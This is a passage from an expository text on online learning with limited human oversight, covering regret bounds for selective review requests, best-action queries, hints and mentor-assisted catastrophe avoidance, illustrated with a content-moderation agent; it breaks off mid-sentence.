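Real rules all make mistakes, so the agent cannot discard a rule after one error. Instead it keeps Hedge's weights and looks at A, the share of the total weight that favours flagging the post. It flags the post with probability A and asks for a review with probability

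4A(1 − A) + η/3

or 1 if that is smaller. If the weight splits evenly, a review is certain. At 90 to 10 the probability is about 36%, and at 99 to 1 it is about 4%. The η/3 keeps a trickle of reviews going even when the rules agree completely, at about one post in 500 for the platform. The agent then divides the observed losses by whatever probability it used.

This formula comes from the proof of Hedge's guarantee, which allows for the rules splitting evenly in every round. When the rules nearly agree, the proof's bound is looser than necessary, so the agent can ask for fewer reviews and accept noisier estimates. Castro and colleagues set the probability of requesting a review close to the lowest value at which the proof still works, so the agent keeps the full-feedback bound of about 1,500 extra errors on any stream of posts. The saving in reviews is not guaranteed. If the rules stay divided,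 the agent keeps asking about nearly every post, and an overseer with a fixed budget would run out.

To bound the number of reviews, Castro and colleagues assume that in every round, whatever has happened before, the same rule has an expected loss at least Δ lower than every other rule's. The bound on the expected number of reviews is then about √T/Δ², leaving out constants and logarithms. The constants are large enough that, for 100 rules and a million posts, the full formula gives more than a million reviews unless Δ is above about 0.32. Few platforms have a rule whose error rate is 32 percentage points lower than every other rule's.

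The method did far better in simulation than this formula suggests. In moderation terms, each simulated post had a random score between 0 and 1, and each of 225 rules flagged the posts above its own cutoff. The best cutoff was 0.5. The right verdicts were noisy, especially for posts close to that cutoff, and in one of the two versions even the best rule was wrong 37.5% of the time. Over 50,000 rounds, averaged across 500 runs, the selective agent had slightly higher regret than an agent with full feedback but used far fewer labels, and it used even fewer in the less noisy version.

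In the noisier version, the best rule beat its nearest neighbours by only about 0.00001 in expected loss, so the formula with Δ is uninformative there. Rules with neighbouring cutoffs give the same verdict on nearly every post, so an agent that cannot tell them apart loses almost nothing and has little reason to ask for feedback. In the theory, these near-duplicates make the problem harder, but in practice they are harmless. How much the platform would save depends on whether its good rules mostly agree, which the simulation ensured by using a single score.

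### Rulings that arrive late

The agent has to keep deciding while it waits for the overseer's rulings, but it can tolerate a limited delay. If every ruling arrives within 100 posts, the agent can run 100 copies of Hedge, each handling every hundredth post, so that each copy has its last ruling before its next decision. With 100 rules and full feedback on a million posts, this raises the regret bound from about 1,500 to about 15,000.

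Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study delays that keep growing. They wanted to model an agent that sees the results of small computations and then predicts the results of ones too large to run. By the time anyone has the computing power to check one prediction, the agent has moved on to much larger problems.

A simple example shows how badly an agent can compare with its benchmark when outcomes are revealed late. The agent predicts a fair coin once, a new coin ten times, another new coin a hundred times, and so on, and it learns how each coin landed only after making all its predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%, with a squared error of 1/4 each time. After six coins the agent has made 111,111 predictions, and this forecast has a total loss of about 27,800. If the last coin landed heads, a gambler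 who always says "heads" does much better, with a loss of at most 11,111, because that coin accounts for 100,000 of the predictions. If the benchmark includes both this gambler and one who always says "tails", no agent's average regret can go to zero.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sequence of predictions, each made after the previous one's outcome was revealed. In the coin example, this leaves one prediction per coin, so the agent learns from six data points instead of 111,111. If some forecaster on the agent's list makes the best possible predictions from the available information, and all the outcomes it predicts are eventually revealed, EvOp's predictions become as good as that forecaster's. There is no guarantee if the list contains only fairly good forecasters. The wait can also be very long, since getting twenty independent outcomes in the coin example takes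 more than 10^19 predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that EvOp is not practical and that calling its time bounds weak is an understatement.

In this example the overseer reveals every outcome, and the agent still learns almost nothing. An overseer who revealed each coin right after the first prediction about it would need to make only six rulings, and the agent could get the other 111,105 predictions right.

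### Naming the instruction that the response would have fitted

The reviewers so far have known the right answer, but for some tasks it is much easier to describe what the agent did than to say what it should have done. Suppose someone tells a household robot to go to the red couch in the corner, and it goes to the wrong place. It takes an expert to show the robot the right sequence of movements, but anyone can give an instruction that fits the route it took, such as "Go round the coffee table and stop in front of the television."

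*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) analyses an agent that learns only from such descriptions. In each round, the agent receives an instruction and a context, such as the layout of the house, and produces a response. A teacher then gives an instruction that describes the response. The agent never sees its reward, which is the probability that the teacher would have described its response with the original instruction. The benchmark is the best response to each instruction. The teacher gives feedback in every round, so the method reduces only the effort per description. The teacher's descriptions determine the reward, so they are correct by definition. A bad response in one round does not affect the next.

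With K possible responses, T rounds and no further assumptions, every agent faces some situation in which its regret is at least √(KT)/8 with probability at least 9%. Misra and colleagues prove this with two instructions, A and B. The teacher describes most responses as A or B with equal probability, but it describes one response as A slightly more often, by √(K/T). To notice this difference, the agent has to try each of the K responses about T/K times, which takes all T rounds.

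A robot that chooses among four directions eight times has 65,536 possible routes, and over a million rounds the lower bound on its regret is 32,000. Each extra move doubles the bound. The number of options matters much more here than for the platform, where regret grows only with √(log n), because the platform can use one ruling on a post to score every rule, while the robot learns nothing about other routes from a description of one.

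The robot can avoid this if routes share features. Misra and colleagues assume that a list of d numbers, the response's features, captures everything about a response that affects the teacher's description, and that the probability of each description is a weighted sum of those numbers. The agent knows the features of every response but has to learn the weights. It can then use a description of one route to learn about others that share its features, such as ending near the television.

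Their algorithm, LORIL, estimates the weights from past descriptions and picks the response with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for responses whose features differ from those already tried, so the agent explores where it knows least. Its regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithms and a term for the number of candidate weightings, and does not depend on K. With ten features and a million rounds, √(dT) is about 3,200, while √(KT) for the 65,536 routes is 256,000. Both figures leave out constants. The features must be known beforehand, and with very many responses, finding the highest-scoring one can be computationally hard.

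The experiments are small and compare LORIL with three methods that received the same kind of feedback: random choice, always taking the response that looked best, and doing that with occasional random exploration. On an artificial task that satisfied all the assumptions, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method, averaged over three runs. On a task in which the agent picked the image that matched an instruction, it had 4.8% less over five runs, although the teacher's descriptions did not fit the assumed form and the agent had to use features learned from other images. Since the feedback was the same, these results show that the bonus helps a little. The experiments did not measure how many descriptions it takes to replace one expert demonstration.

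## Asking the overseer before acting

If a reviewer rules on a post before the platform acts, the platform learns from the ruling and also gets that post right. For an agent that is wrong on 30% of 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 advance rulings spread at random directly prevent only about 3,000 of its 300,000 errors. Yet Russo and colleagues show that advance rulings can divide the agent's regret by a factor that grows with the number of rulings. They call a request for such a ruling a best-action query. In up to k rounds, the agent asks which action is best, and an oracle that is always right answers.

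### Hedge with queries at random times

Before the first round, the agent picks k of the T rounds at random. In those rounds it asks the overseer for the best action and takes it. In every other round it follows a rule drawn by Hedge. After each round it sees the loss of every rule, whether or not it asked, and updates Hedge's weights.

Because the agent picks the rounds without regard to the losses, every round has the same chance, k/T, of being a query. The expected total loss is therefore a mixture:

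loss with k queries = (1 − k/T) × loss of Hedge alone + (k/T) × loss of the offline optimum

On the platform the offline optimum makes no errors, so 10,000 queries simply remove 1% of the errors that Hedge would make alone. As shown earlier, Hedge alone loses at most (L(i) + (log n)/η) / (1 − η), where L(i) is the loss of the best rule. If the agent sets the learning rate η to k/T, multiplying this bound by 1 − k/T cancels the denominator and leaves

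L(i) + (T log n)/k

The regret is at most (T log n)/k. With 100 rules, this bound is about 460 errors for 10,000 queries and 46 for 100,000, while full-feedback Hedge without queries may make 1,500. If even the best action has some loss, the agent subtracts that minimum from each rule's loss before updating its weights, and the same cancellation works.

This cancellation explains why k queries reduce regret by a multiplicative factor. At a learning rate η of 0.01, Hedge's overreaction adds errors equal to roughly 1% of the best rule's total. Having the overseer rule on a random 1% of posts offsets those extra errors. The agent can therefore learn fast, and the only regret left is the (log n)/η from finding the best rule, which halves whenever η doubles.

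Queries directly prevent the fewest errors when the best rule rarely errs, but in that case Hedge also makes few errors beyond the best rule's. With 10,000 queries, the worst case is a best rule that makes about 46,000 errors. A well-tuned Hedge without queries could make about 920 more errors than that rule, and the queries offset half of them. If the best rule makes 300,000 errors, the queries prevent 3,000 and the agent probably makes fewer errors than the rule. With fewer than about √T queries, the reduction is too small to improve on the usual √T rate.

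All this assumes full feedback, which would defeat the purpose on the platform. The result fits tasks where the agent can observe outcomes for free, such as forecasting tomorrow's demand with an expensive analyst on call.

### When the agent sees outcomes only where it asked

On the platform, a more realistic agent sees the right verdict only on the posts it sends to a reviewer. For this case, Russo and colleagues combine their algorithm with label-efficient prediction. With 10,000 reviews, each observed error again counts as 100. That makes Hedge overreact 100 times as strongly, so the learning rate must be 100 times lower, at 0.0001, for the queries to offset the overreaction. In general, the rate becomes (k/T)² and the regret is on the order of T²/k².

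The table gives the resulting rates for a million rounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column shows the rate when the same number of rulings arrive only after the agent has acted.

| Queries k | Asks first, sees all outcomes: min(√T, T/k) | Asks first, sees outcomes only where it asked: min(T/√k, T²/k²) | Sees k outcomes afterwards: T/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
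| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 3,160 |

Holding posts back for a ruling does not improve the rate for up to 10,000 reviews, which is T to the power 2/3, although the reviewed posts themselves are decided correctly. With 100,000 reviews and 100 rules, the guarantee, including constants, is about 920 extra errors for rulings in advance and 9,600 for rulings afterwards.

### Actions that rarely differ

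No agent can beat these rates on every input. The proof uses two actions that nearly always do equally well. In half of the rounds both incur a loss of 1, and in most of the others neither incurs any. With a small probability, 2q, only one of them incurs a loss. One action is slightly more likely to be the one that avoids it, with probability q + ε against q − ε for the other, and the agent does not know which action that is.

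A query beats the better action only in rounds where that action turns out badly, so k queries reduce the agent's loss by less than kq. A smaller q lowers this limit but also makes ε easier to detect, because the agent needs about q/ε² observed rounds to tell which action is better. If the agent sees every outcome, it loses the most when ε is on the order of 1/k and q is on the order of T/k². It then stays unsure throughout the run and loses on the order of εT, or T/k. Russo and colleagues pick the constants so that the queries recover only part of that loss. If the agent sees only k outcomes, the same balance gives a loss on the order of T²/k².

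The rounds in this construction are drawn independently from one distribution, so the rates hold even without an adversary. In that easier setting, the agent can also ask all its questions at the start, then follow the action with the best record.

Here too, the upper and lower bounds on regret match only in their growth rates. With 10,000 queries and every outcome visible, the lower bound is about 0.04 errors and the upper bound for 100 rules is 460, which is a very wide range for a platform deciding how many reviewers to hire.

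### When the agent sees only the result of its own action

Many tasks give the agent less feedback than moderation does. A courier who takes one of two routes learns how long that route took but nothing about the other. Researchers call such problems bandits, after slot machines, and call the actions arms. Russo and colleagues left open whether best-action queries help in bandit problems. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, found that this depends on whether the rewards of different arms are independent.

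If the rewards may be correlated, queries barely help, and the regret with k queries in T rounds is at least of order √(T − k). In the proof, each route is the faster one on half of the days, and the routes differ only in how slow they are on their bad days. A courier who asks for the day's faster route and takes it never sees a route on its bad day, and so learns nothing about which route is better on average. With 900,000 queries in a million rounds, the regret is still at least of order √100,000, or about 316.

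If the rewards are independent, the rate min(T/k, √(T − k)) holds again for a fixed number of arms. When the rewards of two arms vary little, the agent soon finds the better arm by itself. When they vary a lot, the arms can be hard to tell apart, but the better of the two in a given round is often much better than either one's average, so each query brings a large gain. The algorithm has the agent ask in each of the first k rounds, ignore what it saw there, and then run a standard bandit method that takes the variance of each arm into account.

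### Vaguer answers

An overseer who can't name the best action may still point roughly in the right direction. In *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints*, Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2021) study an agent that picks a point in a ball each round, for instance how hard and in which direction to push something. The agent then sees a cost vector, which points in the bad direction, and its loss is the inner product of that vector and the chosen point. A hint is a vector, given before the agent chooses, whose inner product with the cost vector is at least α times the squared length of the cost vector. The agent uses the hint by moving in the opposite direction.

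On the order of √T hints are enough to reduce the regret from √T to log T. Suppose the cost vectors have length 1 and random directions. Without hints, the agent's average loss is zero, but some fixed point will do better by about √T by chance. Over a million rounds, the gap is about 1,000. If α is 1/2, each hint lowers the loss by at least 1/2, so 2,000 hints close the gap. If the costs instead keep pointing in a similar direction, the agent can learn from past costs alone. The algorithm asks for hints at random times and adjusts how often it asks as it goes.

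For α = 1/2 and a million rounds, the explicit bounds are about 40,000 hints and a regret of 1,200, compared with a regret of 4,500 for the underlying method without hints. For a trillion rounds, the two regret bounds are about 2,300 and 4.5 million.

Any agent that uses fewer than order √T hints is back to √T regret, so regret does not rise gradually as hints become scarcer. An agent that makes no random choices needs on the order of T/log T hints, even if all of them are perfect, because an adversary can work out in advance when the agent will ask.

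The logarithmic rate also depends on the shape of the set of options. A ball is strongly convex, meaning that its boundary curves everywhere, so when the cost vectors mostly agree, adding one more moves the best point only slightly. When an agent divides its weight among separate rules, its set of options has corners, and a small change in the record can move the best choice from one rule to another. The T/k lower bound therefore applies to the platform, where 1,000 queries still leave a regret of order 1,000.

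Another modest question is which of two actions will do better. In *Online Learning and Bandits with Queried Hints* (2022), Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues let the agent ask this in every round. The agent draws two actions independently from its current weights, asks which will do better, and takes that one. If it gets full feedback after each round, its regret against the best of n actions is of order log n, however long it runs.

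The proof compares this agent with an imaginary one that updates its weights just before each round instead of just after, and would therefore have constant regret. It only needs to show that the better of two draws from the old weights is at least as good as one draw from the new weights. Suppose a draw from the old weights is wrong half the time. With a learning rate of 0.4, one update can shrink any probability by a factor of at most e^0.4, or about 1.49, so a draw from the new weights is still wrong at least 33.5% of the time. Two draws from the old weights are both wrong only 25% of the time. For Hedge, this argument limits the regret to (log n)/0.4, or about 12 errors for 100 rules.

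On the platform, the overseer needs to make one ruling when two rules disagree on a post and none when they agree. If 90% of the weight favours the same verdict on each post, two rules drawn at random according to their weights disagree on 18% of posts. The number of questions is therefore still proportional to T, and the agent also needs the right verdict on every post afterwards to update its weights.

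Comparisons also help in bandit problems with independent arms, but the original regret bound for n arms and T rounds was of order n² log T. For 100 arms and a million rounds that is about 138,000, worse than the 10,000 or so that an agent can achieve without comparisons. *Bandits with Probing* (Guan, 2026) lowers the order to n, the time it takes to try every arm, and the agent needs to see only the reward it earns from the better of its two arms. However, the proof's constant is so large that the explicit bound for 100 arms exceeds a million. If the agent sees no rewards and learns only which arm won each comparison, its regret can grow in proportion to T with as few as three arms, because an arm that wins often may win by very little.

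### Consulting some of many advisers

The oracles so far never err. An investor with 100 financial advisers has the opposite problem of too many opinions, any of which may be bad, and a fee for each. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, let the agent consult M of its N advisers per round. It draws one adviser by Hedge's weights and follows that advice. Once the outcome is known, it asks M − 1 others, picked at random, what they would have advised, and uses their answers only to update the weights. As in label-efficient prediction, it divides each observed loss by the probability of having consulted that adviser. The regret against the best single adviser is at most

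2 × √((N/M) × T log N)

For 100 advisers and a million rounds, consulting all of them gives a bound of about 4,300, consulting ten gives 13,600 and consulting one gives 42,900. Consulting 90% fewer advisers therefore roughly triples the bound.

An agent can also ask an expert for an answer and then decide not to follow it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) analyses an agent that learns when the expert's answers need correcting. The regret from learning how to use the answers grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, rather than the number of rounds, so 10,000 requests in a million rounds contribute on the order of 100 instead of 1,000. The regret from judging how risky it is to act without an answer still grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

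### When to ask and when to guess

In these models the overseer's budget is fixed in advance. An alternative is to penalize each question and let the agent decide how many to ask. In a seminar talk, *Learning with Minimal Human Feedback*, Proutiere (2026) presented such a problem, in which a system that answers users' questions can either consult a human expert or guess. The talk is based on *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments use a reward of −1 for asking the expert, +1 for a right guess and −10 for a wrong guess.

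If the agent is right with probability p, a guess earns p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 11p − 10. This is at least −1, the reward for asking, only if p is at least 9/11, so the agent should guess only if it is at least 82% sure. If a wrong guess earned −100, the threshold would be 98%. Early on, the agent should sometimes ask even when it is surer than that, because the expert's answer will help with later questions, whereas the agent never finds out whether a guess was right.

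The benchmark is an agent that knows the expert's answer to every question and never has to ask. This is a far stricter standard than the best single rule, but it comes with easier assumptions, since the expert is always right and the questions are drawn independently from one distribution. Réveillard and colleagues represent each question as a point in d-dimensional space and assume that the points with the same answer form a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

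Their cautious algorithm acts without asking only when it is certain of the right verdict. Suppose that every post on the platform has a single score between 0 and 1, and that the reviewer flags all posts above some cutoff unknown to the agent. If a new post's score lies between the scores of two posts that the reviewer has flagged, the agent can safely flag it. Likewise, it can leave up a post whose score lies between those of two posts that the reviewer left up. In all other cases the agent asks.

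The agent rarely has to ask the overseer. Of the first m posts with the same correct verdict, the latest has the highest or lowest score with probability 2/m, and the agent needs to ask only in that case. Adding up these probabilities gives at most about 2 log T questions per verdict, or 55 in total for a million posts. Each question adds 2 to the regret compared with a correct guess, so the regret is at most about 110. In one dimension, no algorithm can improve on the logarithmic rate.

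A spammer could break this guarantee by making every new post score in the middle of the gap that always remains between the highest-scoring post the reviewer has left up and the lowest-scoring one flagged. The agent would then have to ask nearly every time or accept a constant risk of error. Réveillard and colleagues point out that any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T against such an adversary.

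With more dimensions, the bound for the cautious algorithm grows no faster than (log T)^d and is useful only when T is exponentially large in d. Language models represent a question with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so in practice the algorithm would ask almost every time. For runs of up to e^d rounds, the paper offers a method that asks until it has located the centre of each group of questions, then always guesses the group whose centre is nearest. If the N groups are equally common and far enough apart, its regret is proportional to N log N. For 100 possible answers, the explicit bound is about 11,400, whereas asking a million times would give a regret of two million.

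A third algorithm guesses whenever a question is much closer to the known examples of one answer than to those of any other answer. It has no proven bound, but it did best in the experiments. On questions from the website Quora with 1,103 possible answers, it had lower regret than the centre-based method and two older methods, averaged over three runs. The centre-based method did poorly because the run was too short for it to locate so many centres. The third algorithm's reported regret is probably a little too low, because the researchers reported the result for whichever closeness threshold had worked best, whereas an agent in use would have to choose its threshold before seeing the questions. They reported the strongest rival's result in the same way.

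## Asking for help when one mistake is final

Regret counts errors without distinguishing which posts they occur on. With 100 rules and full feedback, Hedge makes at most about 1,500 more errors than the best rule on 1,000,000 posts, but the bound allows every one of those extra errors to be a credible threat of violence left up. Raising the penalty for such errors doesn't help, because the usual bounds are proportional to the largest possible loss. If leaving up a threat carries a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the bound rises from 1,500 to 1,500,000, which still allows 1,500 such errors. If a single mistake is final, the agent needs a way to avoid ever making it.

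### Errors that come due after training

Christiano has defended a way of getting reliable answers from a regret bound. Suppose a bound allows a system 5,000 more errors than any model in some comparison class, and the system has made 4,000 of them in training. A critic objected that it could then get the next 1,000 questions wrong without breaking the bound. Christiano replied that the bound holds for every sequence of questions, including one that repeats the same question. If some model in the class answers that question correctly, the system must be right at least once in 1,001 attempts, which would probably be a tiny fraction of its training. Guaranteeing a majority of right answers would take 2,001 attempts. This method works only if wrong attempts do no harm, so a surgical robot couldn't use it to decide where to cut by making repeated incisions.

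The critic then asked about errors that appear later. The exchange was about iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI systems on hard questions by having people, helped by weaker AI systems, break them down into easier ones. If circumstances change after training, the system may start making errors that training didn't remove, and people would have to supply more feedback when AI systems think far faster than they do. The developers could wait for the feedback and fall behind their competitors, or carry on without enough of it.

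Christiano agreed that this could happen and said that the same is true of any machine-learning system, although one that doesn't depend on human judgement can get its new training data from the world itself. He hoped that people would only have to answer very simple questions, so that what the system learned from them would still hold when the world changed. He thought there was a more than 50% chance of reducing the human role to small questions, or removing it altogether, if iterated amplification works at all. If the human role can't be reduced that far, he suggested training on a wider range of situations that might come up. None of this is guaranteed to work, and the critic's problem remains for any overseer whose judgements depend on details that change.

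### Looking for catastrophes in advance

Two mathematical models of learning to avoid rare catastrophes came from an idea by Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher. The simpler model has a test phase in which catastrophes do no harm, either because they are simulated or because overseers only evaluate what the agent would have done. The agent must then choose one of K rules to follow in deployment.

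In situation x, rule i earns a reward R(x, i) between 0 and b and causes a catastrophe with probability C(x, i). Its payoff is

R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ

where τ is the risk tolerance. With τ = 0.001, one catastrophe cancels out 1,000 units of reward. The benchmark is the rule with the highest average payoff in deployment. If the agent tests the rules on ordinary situations, finding a rule within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ takes a number of trials of order

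K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

The term b + 1/τ is the range of the payoffs. If a payoff is nearly always close to 1 but very rarely −1,000, estimating its average takes a very large sample.

The remedy is to test each rule on situations in which it seems likely to cause a catastrophe. The agent starts with a guess at where each rule's catastrophes lie and draws test situations from that guess. To correct for this, it gives less weight to situations that are more common in the tests than in real life. It also caps the penalty in any one test at a(b + ε), where a measures the quality of the guess. With a = 10, the guess may make a dangerous situation up to ten times rarer among a rule's catastrophes than it really is, but no more than that. The number of trials is then of order

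K × (b + a(b + ε))² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

which no longer depends on τ. For b = 1, τ = 0.001, a = 10 and ε = 0.1, the range shrinks from 1,001 to 12, and the number of trials falls by a factor of (1,001/12)², or about 7,000.

The agent rejects dangerous rules even with the cap. By assumption, at least one rule never causes a catastrophe, so its average payoff is at least 0. Any rule within ε of the best must therefore have an average penalty below b + ε, or 1.1 in the example. If a rule's true average penalty is 1.1 or more, its average in the capped tests is also at least 1.1, and the agent rejects it.

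Part of the saving comes from comparing the method with a wasteful one. The agent could instead test each rule repeatedly and discard it at the first catastrophe. Suppose a rule always causes a catastrophe in one kind of situation, which makes up one in 1,000 ordinary situations. Catching this rule with 99% probability takes about 4,600 ordinary tests. If the agent has a guess with a = 10, at least one test in ten ends in catastrophe, so 44 tests are enough, about 100 times fewer. However, this simpler method discards rules whose risk is small enough to be worth taking.

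Both methods need the guess to be reasonably good for every rule and every kind of catastrophe, since the agent may never test for a danger the guess leaves out. The agent must also know how often each situation occurs in deployment. If the system can break out of its simulation, the tests are no longer harmless.

### Checking while in use

The other model has no separate test phase, and an adversary chooses the rewards and risks in every round. The agent picks one of K actions at random according to its weights, then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to check it. A check reveals the action's reward and risk, but the agent earns nothing in that round. If the agent doesn't check, it takes the action and receives the payoff without seeing it. The benchmark is taking the best single action in every round without ever checking.

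The agent also has an estimate of how often it should check each choice. The ideal probability is the smaller of 1 and C/(zτ), where C is the risk of catastrophe and z is the largest penalty the agent will tolerate in one round. The estimates must never be too low, and their total must be at most a constant factor times the ideal total. The agent checks with the estimated probability or at a base rate, whichever is higher, and uses Exp3, a version of Hedge for bandit problems, to learn from the checks.

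If z is T^(1/6) and the base rate is T^(−1/6), the regret and the number of checks are both of order T^(5/6), regardless of τ. For a million rounds, the base rate is one check per ten rounds, and T^(5/6) is 100,000. But the constants in the regret bound are large. With ten actions, the full bound is more than 1.3 million, which exceeds the most reward the agent could earn in a million rounds.

The protection against catastrophes is much stronger, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the estimates are never too low, the agent always checks a choice whose risk is zτ or more. The total risk it takes without checking is therefore at most zτT, which is one in ten trillion for a million rounds and τ = 10^−20. But the agent must already be able to recognize which choices might be catastrophic. The model also assumes that one action is always safe. Many systems can safely do nothing,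 but stopping all control of a self-driving car on a motorway would be dangerous.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) gives the agent a mentor instead of advance estimates of danger. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts by itself or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

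The average payoff can be high even when this product is low. An agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk in every round has an average payoff of 0.999999, but only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds.

The benchmark is the mentor, and regret is the difference between two logarithms:

R(T) = log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs)

If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through the run and the agent has a 98% chance, the regret is about 0.01. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as T grows, which is far stricter than requiring sublinear regret. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

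The mentor may make mistakes, but their payoff must never fall below some fixed positive number. If the mentor would probably cause a catastrophe as well, an agent that matches them isn't safe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid such applications altogether. The comparison with the mentor also covers only the situations that the agent meets, so it leaves out the harm of steering into worse ones. This is a problem for agents whose actions change later situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) study it in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

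The agent never sees its payoffs, unlike agents in most online learning problems. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and survives still doesn't know how likely a crash was. The agent can learn only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about.

### Local generalization

Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation. They call this local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, y) is the payoff of action y there, then for any two situations x and x′

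|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. For example, if a doctor ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. With L at 0.01 per millimetre, copying the doctor's decision lowers the chance of avoiding harm by at most 0.001.

Local generalization is an assumption about the consequences of the mentor's decisions, so the decisions can change abruptly. A doctor might ignore every spot below 5 mm and investigate every larger one. The assumption still holds if ignoring a 5.1 mm spot is only slightly more dangerous than investigating it. It holds automatically if the mentor always takes the best action and each action's payoff changes gradually from one situation to the next.

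The method fails if the agent's measure of distance misses something important. Two prescriptions that differ only in the position of a decimal point are nearly identical as text, but one may be fatal. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs a numerical description of situations that places such cases far apart.

### Why too few questions can be fatal

Local generalization alone does not prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T will almost certainly cause one in a long enough run, even if the mentor never would.

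In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. The range is divided into equal sections, and a separate coin flip for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L/2 times the section's length. A question reveals the safe action in one section but nothing about the others.

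Suppose there are 20,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent may ask 10,000 questions in a million rounds. At least 10,000 sections never get a question, and about 500,000 rounds fall in them. The agent guesses wrong in about half of those rounds. A wrong guess carries a risk of one in 80,000 on average and never more than one in 40,000, but 250,000 wrong guesses reduce the agent's chance of getting through the run to about 4%, while the mentor is certain to get through.

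There must be more sections than questions, or the agent could ask about every section. There must also be fewer sections than rounds, because otherwise wrong guesses would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of survival. A suitable number always exists if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, and with k questions the worst-case regret is then at least of order L × √(T/k).

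### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The mentor in this proof can follow any pattern of coin flips. To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. They use two standard measures of richness.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of decisions. For example, suppose the class contains every rule that flags posts with scores between a lower and an upper cutoff. For two posts with scores of 0.3 and 0.6, it has rules that flag both, neither, only the first or only the second. With three posts, no rule can flag the lowest and the highest without also flagging the middle one, so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

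The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on every deterministic agent while some rule in the class remains right about everything. Suppose all harmful posts come from one unknown account, and each rule in the class flags a different account. An agent that removes nothing until its first error learns the account from that error and never errs again. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 1, however many accounts there are.

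A class can have a small VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone dimension. One example is the class of rules that flag every post above a cutoff between 0 and 1. Like the spammer in the previous section, an adversary can always place the next post in the middle of the gap where the cutoff may still lie, because the gap shrinks but never closes.

The main guarantee holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also holds if only the VC dimension is finite, provided that the adversary cannot choose situations exactly. Instead, the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each round, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution (100 times if σ = 0.01). This limit stops the adversary from aiming at an ever-smaller gap. When no catastrophe is possible, the same conditions allow an agent with ordinary feedback to achieve sublinear regret.

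Local generalization is necessary even when the class is simple. Suppose the mentor takes an unusual action only in one short interval, and any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. This class again has VC dimension 2. If the interval covers 1/20,000 of the range, an agent that asks 10,000 questions has at least an even chance of never asking about it, and about 50 of a million random situations fall inside it. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, every agent that asks a sublinear number of questions has unbounded worst-case regret on such a class.

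### Following a default learner and asking when unsure

Their algorithm uses Hedge as a default learner and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The policy class may be infinite, so the agent first replaces it with a finite list that contains a good enough approximation of every policy in the class. Each situation is described by n numbers, and ε is a small number that the designer sets. In every round the agent does the following:

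1. With probability 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy on the list that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor showed that same action. If the distance is more than ε^(1/n), it asks the mentor. If not, it takes the proposed action.

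The distance test counts only situations in which the mentor took the proposed action. If Hedge proposes ignoring a 6 mm spot, the agent asks for help unless the doctor has ignored a spot of nearly that size, no matter how many 6 mm spots the doctor has investigated.

Hedge limits the number of times the agent departs from the mentor to order dTε/σ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of the class. The distance test limits the added risk of each departure to L × ε^(1/n), because the mentor took the same action in a situation at most ε^(1/n) away. With Hedge alone, one departure could be fatal, while the distance test alone could let the agent run a small extra risk in nearly every round.

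Hedge with random questions comes from Russo and colleagues, whose guarantee covered only an adversary that fixes everything in advance. Plaut and colleagues show that it also holds against one that reacts to the agent's earlier choices. Setting ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)) then gives, up to constant factors,

regret: (dL/(σμ₀)) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ)

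where μ₀ is the lowest payoff that the mentor ever gets and D is the largest distance between two situations. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, σ drops out. If regret is the difference between the sums of the payoffs instead of their products, the same bound holds without μ₀. These formulas are for two actions. With more, both bounds are multiplied by the number of actions.

The powers of T show how strongly the guarantee depends on n. For a million rounds they are:

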